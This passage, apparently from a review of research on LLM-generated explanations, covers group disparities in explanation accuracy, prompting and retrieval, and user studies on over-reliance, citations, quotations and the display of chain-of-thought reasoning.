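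Reordering doesn't explain the low agreement on signs. The explanations for patients also left out feature values and scored zero for value agreement, so the scoring may count omissions as errors. Some signs may be missing only because the wording was vague. Still, a single prompt that named the patient as the reader reached 99% agreement on signs, yet LLM judges ranked the full system's explanations for patients higher. A developer who relied on such rankings could easily choose the version that gives patients less information about what raised or lowered their risk.

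### Differences between social groups

An explanation can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such differences by generating each explanation with the person's real attributes (such as sex, age and race) in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped. The scoring models had not used these attributes.

Accuracy differed between groups mainly because the model misread some of the other features for everyone, and those features were more common in some groups. In data on employees, having 1 to 5 years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. About half of the women had that much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, the model gave the most important feature the right sign for 37% of women and 70% of men. There was a similar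 gap between age groups, and labelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy.

Other differences came from the attributes themselves. In its explanations for 38% of non-white law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race or gender had played no role in the decision. It did so for only 12% of white applicants, and for 10% of the non-white applicants when the researchers relabelled them as white. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so this disclaimer left less room for the features. Those for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't.

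Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most differences of this second kind, but not the differences in accuracy. It also made GPT-4o mini misstate more feature values for women. With the attributes withheld, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

### What step-by-step prompting and retrieval add

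The best evidence for step-by-step prompting comes from checking explanations rather than writing them. Explingo's grader often failed to detect that an explanation had left out features until its prompt told it to go through the features one by one. Step-by-step reasoning also improved its accuracy grades, although Zytek and colleagues don't report how much that change alone contributed.

Reasoning probably helps little with writing the explanation, because the table already contains the order, signs and values, and the model mainly has to copy them correctly. It also did little to correct signs in a related task, where models classified financial data themselves and then reported how each feature had affected their answers. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), asking for a rationale raised one model's agreement with SHAP only from 50.0% to 57.2%.

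There is even less evidence for retrieval. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues suggested retrieving guides or textbooks to add context to explanations but didn't test this. *PONTE* (2026) describes a system that can retrieve passages from selected domain sources to support its arguments. In the paper's survey, 17 people gave the explanations good ratings as a whole, but these ratings don't show what retrieval contributed.

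Retrieval could supply a source for some claims about the world. A study of borrowers might support the claim that people who often change jobs miss more payments. The lender could cite the study for that claim, but not to explain why the scoring model deducted 0.06.

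## What readers do with explanations and sources

Suppose a loan officer reviews a language model's recommendations, each with an explanation and citations to the lender's documents. The explanations and citations are useful if they help the officer approve sound recommendations and reject faulty ones. They could fail to help even when every citation is correct, because the officer may never open the documents or may find a wrong explanation as convincing as a right one.

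### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about how to act. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

An explanation can make people accept more answers of both kinds without improving their judgement. Suppose the officer reviews 100 recommendations, half of them wrong:

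| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| With explanations | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The officer makes 60 correct decisions either way, because accepting 10 more right recommendations is offset by accepting 10 more wrong ones. If the model were right 90 times out of 100, the same acceptance rates would raise the total from 60 to 76. The officer would be no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and accepting every recommendation would give 90 correct decisions. Total accuracy can therefore hide over-reliance, so it helps to look at right and wrong recommendations separately.

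### Passages, explanations or both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation with a verdict that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

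The table gives the share of correct judgements, split by whether the single explanation had the right verdict. The same split applies to every group, including those that didn't see that explanation.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
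| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Readers judged claims about equally well with explanations (74% correct) and with passages (73%), compared with 59% for the claim alone. Explanations took them 1.0 minute per claim and passages took 2.5. But readers' accuracy with explanations depended on the explanations having the right verdict, which they did 78% of the time. When the explanations were wrong, readers did worse than people who saw only the claim. If only half the explanations had been right, the rates in the table would give 61% correct with explanations and 66.5% with passages. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

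Many RAG systems do something close to showing the passages along with the explanation, so the result is rather discouraging. Participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but their accuracy when the explanation was wrong was 43%, not significantly better than the 35% for explanations alone. Giving arguments for and against the claim reduced over-reliance, but it made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. The model could argue well for a false claim. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The argument for it repeated the false ranking, while the argument against it correctly gave fifth.

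When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, their most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled as false a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. People who also had the passages mostly relied on the passages instead.

The groups were small and the model is old. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such claims, but it might also contradict itself less often, and contradictions were the clue that readers used most.

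### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. A response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. In the table, the share of correct answers is averaged over Theta's right and wrong responses.

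| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants correct | Minutes, Theta right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but added some time. Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

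On these figures, readers give more correct answers with sources and an explanation than with sources alone when the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone are still better at limiting over-reliance, which may matter more when accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm.

Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This evidence is tentative because the inconsistent explanations belonged to only three questions, but it suggests that a system that removes contradictions from a draft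 without correcting the answer could make readers worse off.

Kim and colleagues point out that their sources were real and tended to be accurate and relevant, and warn that broken or useless links might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Models often cite pages that don't support their claims, so the benefit of sources in this study may not carry over to ordinary use.

They also interviewed 16 people who had used ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers, some because it gave sources and others because it responded step by step. Citations and written steps may therefore lead readers to confuse support for an answer with an account of how the model produced it.

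### Whether readers open the citations

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, but the students rarely used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

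People may spend little time reading sources even when a task requires them to cite some. In a study by He and Liu, *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot and had to cite at least four sources. On average, they opened the full text of fewer than one source per exchange with the chatbot, and spent 23 to 69 seconds reading sources during the whole task, depending on the layout.

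Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. People trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them when they included references, and the effect was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions, although relevant citations raised it more. Participants checked the citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, by hovering over a number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations.

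### Quotations, gaps and the number of citations

If readers won't open a source, a developer can show them the evidence directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with people who rated the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

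Search results with selected quotations raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This group didn't see the assistant's verdicts. When the verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, so the quotations did no harm. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were about 85% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tutoring decisions, where written reasoning from an AI increased over-reliance but highlighting the relevant text did not.

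This is good evidence for showing quotations before a verdict, or instead of one. But the benefit may not last. In a later round with more practised raters, quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made raters less accurate.

The study put the quotations in a list, so it doesn't show that they work best beside each claim. He and Liu come closer to testing that with four layouts, one of which placed a card with a short extract in a sidebar, level with the citation. As the chatbot gave more citations, essays written with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking, while scores in the other layouts mostly stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar did worse than a list that readers had to open. A language model scored the essays, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone caught a false claim. None of the layouts significantly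 changed trust.

Other work mainly shows that people want such designs. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 47% of 203 peer reviewers reported that checking citations took substantial mental effort, and some asked for pop-up cards showing the source. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a design that splits a sentence into claims and shows supporting and contradicting extracts for each. Contradicting extracts could be especially useful to the loan officer, who needs to see the guarantor exception as well as the 40% limit.

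Telling readers what the sources don't cover, for example with "Our documents do not say whether we would approve a smaller loan", is sensible, but these experiments don't test it directly. In the nearest evidence, Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show how confident the model was, and this lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. Readers may also misunderstand a stated gap. In Si and colleagues' study, a participant read a correct explanation that the evidence didn't support a claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, but still judged the claim true. A specific statement of what is missing may work better than a general signal of doubt, but this would need testing.

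The advice to use fewer, better citations is also mostly untested. Ding and colleagues found that readers trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, so a developer can probably cut weak citations without losing readers' trust. But people shown five citations were more likely to check at least one. The experiment didn't compare one good citation with five mediocre ones, or measure whether readers caught more errors.

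A developer can also prompt readers to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people using AI to write. Over-reliance was lowest with a prompt about assumptions and highest with a "what if" prompt, so developers need to test the wording.

### Whether to show the chain of thought

A chain of thought gives readers more to check, and its format affects how well they check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. With plain steps, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct examples. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, the figures were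 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet more participants chose this format as their overall favourite than any other. People's preference for an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them find mistakes.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study. The examples were also short, with about four steps on average, and participants knew they were looking for errors. A reasoning model may write far longer explanations for readers who aren't looking for errors.

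*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied which errors people notice. Each of 800 participants read one chain of thought about a moral question with a picture. They reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they trusted the model. Trust closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict.

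These experiments support showing short, plain steps without confident language to someone whose job is to find errors. They don't show that the loan officer would make better decisions with a full chain of thought. If the branch manager's note influenced the recommendation but doesn't appear in the steps, that is an omission, the kind of error participants missed most often. An officer who already agrees with the refusal is even less likely to look for the omission.
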